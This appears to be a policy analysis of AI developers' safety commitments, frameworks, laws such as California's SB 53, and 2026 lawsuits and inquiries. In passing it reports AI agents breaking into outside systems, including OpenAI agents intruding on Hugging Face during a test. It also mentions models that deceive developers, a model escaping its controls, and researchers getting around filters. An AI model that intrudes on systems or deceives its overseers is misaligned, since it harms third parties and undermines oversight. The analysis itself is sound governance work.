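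Feasibility helps explain the high score for labelling. Eight of the companies made models that produce audio or images, and they averaged 84%, mostly by following an industry standard. The other eight got full marks because they had nothing to label. But feasibility does not explain why eight companies showed no sign of rewarding outsiders who find flaws in their AI systems. Such rewards are fairly cheap, and companies have little reason to keep them secret, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

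Under the commitment on public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Customers want to know what a model can do before they pay for it and can buy elsewhere if the company won't tell them, but people whom an untested model might hurt usually have no such choice. This favours the stakeholder power explanation, although evaluations also cost more than descriptions, and some of the 16 companies develop few models of their own.

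Information sharing was similarly uneven. Every company had joined a forum for it, which takes little effort, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the US government. Overall, companies did best on commitments that were easy to meet or helped to sell the product, which fits the feasibility and power accounts better than the harm account. But the companies with the most dangerous models scored highest, as the harm account predicts. These companies also get the most attention from governments and the press, so the study can't show whether the danger or the attention explains their higher scores.

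### What companies prohibit on paper

Companies also make promises about how they will let people use their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the rules that 30 developers of general-purpose models had set for their users by April 2024. These rules are part of the contract or licence that a user accepts. Klyman found 127 different prohibited uses across the policies. Anthropic listed 69, Cohere and OpenAI listed 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi listed six.

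| Prohibited use | Developers that listed it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Building a competing service or training another model | 22 |
| Harming children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Promoting eating disorders | 4 |

Klyman thinks some developers may have responded more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability, since more of them explicitly banned misinformation than child abuse material. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all 30 policies also banned illegal content in general. That ban covers child abuse material but not most false statements, so developers had more need to mention misinformation separately.

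The ban on competing services is better evidence that developers' rules are linked to their interests. More than five times as many developers banned competing services as mentioned eating disorders, which can be fatal. Still, a company can easily foresee that a rival will copy its model, but it may not have thought of every way a chatbot can hurt someone.

A company with a longer list of bans does not necessarily protect people better. Anthropic's list may be longer than OpenAI's only because its lawyers described similar dangers in more detail. Developers that let anyone download their models listed more prohibited uses on average (24.5) than those that kept control of them (20), even though they usually can't see what people do with the downloaded copies. Klyman suggests that these developers were freer to add bans because they were less able to enforce them.

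Even developers that could enforce their rules rarely published how often they did so, and researchers repeatedly found ways around their filters. Written bans also place much of the responsibility on users. Holding the user responsible makes some sense for a fraudster, but a ban on self-harm content does little for a suicidal teenager, who needs the company to change what the chatbot says. Meta's licence for its Llama models went further by requiring users to cover Meta's costs if somebody sued over their use of the model, while Microsoft and others were promising to cover their own customers' costs in copyright cases.

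A company can also easily remove a ban it wrote itself. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly removed a line banning "military and warfare" uses, which made it easier for the company to work with armed forces.

### Responsibility without accountability

De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, argue that companies use the language of safety to present themselves as the natural judges of what is safe. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 relevant results for each company, 75 documents in all. They used critical discourse analysis, which studies how a text's wording gives some people authority and leaves others out. Two of them developed categories for what the documents discussed and how, and tested these on samples. One then applied the categories to the whole collection.

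They distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies assigned responsibility to themselves, governments, researchers and users, but rarely made clear who would be accountable for harm. When the companies discussed consequences in these documents, they tended to urge restraint. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

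The analysis depends on the researchers' interpretation, and it covers what three companies wrote, not what they did. Some of the documents also don't fit the argument well. Google wrote that it would be "undemocratic" to leave certain uses of AI to companies, and all three companies supported some outside assessment. The distinction is still useful for judging a promise, because an injured person can complain to a company that said it would remove an image within 48 hours, but has nobody to complain to if companies say only that everybody must work together on safety.

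### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

Companies made more specific promises at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including Samsung, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to state in its framework at what point risks would become intolerable and how it would keep them below that point. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

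Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published such policies. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such a policy, including ten of the original sixteen. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and published it after six months.

Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow it promptly. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a safety report and published one weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused it of breaking promises it made in Seoul. Google, which had called the first version of the model experimental, said it was keeping those promises.

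Developers have also revised their frameworks, sometimes to make them stricter and sometimes to leave themselves more room.

| Revision | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Added precautions against models that deceive their developers, but said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules | Precautions protect society only if developers adopt them widely |
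| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | The risk might already exist, and OpenAI would relax them only if this did not meaningfully add to it |
| Google, September 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale | Such models could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations |
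| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and promised regular risk reports and some outside review | Stopping alone would not help if less careful competitors carried on |

Anthropic had also loosened its policy in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 with new filters against biological weapons. After the change, its stricter security level no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model's weights.

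The argument about competitors has some force. Suppose three developers each add a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year. If one stops, it loses its whole business, while the public still faces two thirds of the risk, or more if the other two expand to serve its customers. Each developer therefore has reason to leave stopping to the others, which is Olson's free-rider problem. But if every developer reserves the right to match the least careful one, their frameworks will protect the public least when competition is strongest.

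In September, five months after OpenAI decided to stop tracking persuasion, Google revised its framework to include a threshold for manipulation. Including one was evidently feasible, even though victims of manipulation have hardly any power over either company. Google's framework alone can't show whether the company would delay a profitable model that crossed the threshold.

### The White House accord of 2026

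The White House obtained new promises on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken into outside systems. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards.

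After studying the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues had recommended that future ones be specific, fit each company's role and let the public verify what companies do. The accord does better on the third point by calling for outside evaluators. But it is only one page long, which leaves little room for detail, and it applies the same terms to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to companies that run chatbots.

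The accord may also have helped the companies avoid stricter rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This fits Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's explanation of why firms restrain themselves. However, the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start."

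### Anthropic's training delay

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly, and that commercial competition could make the risks worse. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

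Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

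The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed only one training run, and its staff can continue other research and use any better methods they find when training begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, and any such forecast is very uncertain. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later than they would have without it.

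Amodei also proposed that developers wait before they use a much more capable model to help build its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. The AI Futures Project estimated that a 14-day wait, kept in place while AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. It estimated that the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months.

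Nine months before the delay, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training when its safeguards were not ready, yet it then held back a training run for much the same reason. A company may therefore do more than it commits to in writing, as well as less. The delay is some evidence for the harm and values accounts, since Anthropic may lose part of its lead and the benefits go mostly to people with no power over the company. But better security also protects Anthropic's own property, and by November the company was under pressure from politicians, regulators and employees in its industry.

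### Letting outsiders check

People whom an AI model might harm often know as little about the danger as DuPont's neighbours did, so a remedy that informs outsiders can also give victims power.

Anthropic has begun letting independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. These evaluators can see how a company behaves between releases, which a test of the finished model can't show, and can compare its public claims with its internal records.

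Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that voluntary monitoring is a poor imitation of banking supervision, to which Amodei had compared it. Bank supervisors can change a bank's conduct because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator who works only at the company's invitation can publish criticism if the agreement allows it, but cannot force the company to act. The company might also choose a gentler evaluator next time.

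Publication would still have some value, since a regulator or court could act on the evaluator's findings. Lifland supports the proposal to make embedded evaluators mandatory and would also let the government block dangerous models. He accepts that officials would have to make disputed judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is immature. But he thinks this is better than trusting companies to judge their own products.

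### Incident reports and whistleblowers

California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic AI risks, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

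Reports can reveal a pattern that no single victim could see. But California keeps its reports confidential, so a person who was harmed may never learn that the company filed one. Publishing the reports in full could help somebody repeat an incident, for example by detailing how a model escaped its controls. The state plans to publish anonymous summaries instead. A company may also not report at all, as many American chemical companies did not until the government offered them lower penalties.

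Employees can expose what a company leaves out. Basu cites a *New York Times* investigation which reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares if they criticised the company. It dropped these terms after journalists reported them.

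SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its strongest protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company, or a contractor who regularly reads disturbing conversations, may have less protection. Companies can reasonably object that wider protection would make it harder to keep secrets such as security arrangements. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by protecting reports to a regulator but not publication of the secrets.

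### Making published policies binding

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer makes an important change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law thus turns promises that companies could once ignore into legal duties, without the legislature having to decide in advance which tests or filters are best.

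One drawback is that companies now have a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy voluntary, so the law does not necessarily bind a company to everything it has promised elsewhere. Vague wording can also protect a developer. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply to that model but admitted the wording was ambiguous.

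The penalties may also be too small. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would save $20 million by skipping a precaution it had promised. A $1 million penalty would not deter it, even if the penalty were certain. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, which for this company would be $1.5 billion. Skipping the precaution would then lose the company money on average if the chance of the maximum fine exceeded 20/1,500, or about 1.3%.

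Neither law helps much with most diffuse harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that helped fraudsters take $200 each from a million people in separate scams would fall outside this definition. Injured people also can't sue under SB 53, so they depend on an official to act for them, as victims of intimate image abuse do.

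### The lawsuits and the FTC's inquiry

In late 2026, officials and campaign groups tried to use older laws against AI developers. None of these cases had produced a final decision by early December.

| Action | Who brought it | What they want or allege |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry confirmed in October | The FTC, into Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents and testimony on possible violations of consumer protection law |
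| Lawsuit of 12 November | Public Citizen and other nonprofits, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division | A halt to further development of the most advanced models |
| Lawsuit of 16 November | California, against OpenAI | Alleges that inadequate safeguards led to an attack by OpenAI's agents on another company |

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could in effect enforce some voluntary promises without a new law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency opened an inquiry that summer. But the FTC can also use this power selectively. The inquiry covers Anthropic, which Judge Lin found the same administration had punished for its public criticism. Even if the FTC has good reasons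 for its questions, companies may wonder whether strong safeguards would protect them better than friends in government.

California's lawsuit concerns an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The victim was a company that could identify the intruder, which makes the case easier than one over a harm that nobody can trace. A lawsuit like this gives less protection to people who never learn what hurt them.

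Public Citizen and its allies are suing to halt frontier AI development before the worst harm occurs. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they rely on California laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the state's main unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property. The risk of deaths in a future disaster does not meet that requirement, so the groups will probably have to prove losses of their own.

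There is also a good argument that a judge should not decide whether a whole industry may continue. A court hears from the parties to one case and cannot easily weigh the medical research that a halt might delay, or negotiate with China. Using executives' warnings against them could also lead other companies to say nothing. An AI developer that expects its risk reports to appear in a complaint may, like DuPont, decide to investigate less. Lawmakers could limit this by making the reports compulsory, so that companies could also be penalized for not reporting.

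### Who would control the rules

A common objection to all these remedies is that the largest developers would end up controlling them. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small competitors, and they know the most about the technology, so officials turn to them for advice. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

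Exempting smaller companies reduces the first problem. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Amodei's proposals include a similar threshold. These exemptions make it hard to argue that the rules would crush a start-up, but a small developer can also release a dangerous model.

It is harder to prevent developers from influencing the people who check their models. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they depend on a handful of developers for access. A public agency could assign evaluators and pay them from a fee on every large developer, so that no company could replace an evaluator it disliked. But the agency would need staff who understood the models, and many of them would have worked for the developers or hope to, much as the West Virginia official went on to join DuPont's consultants.
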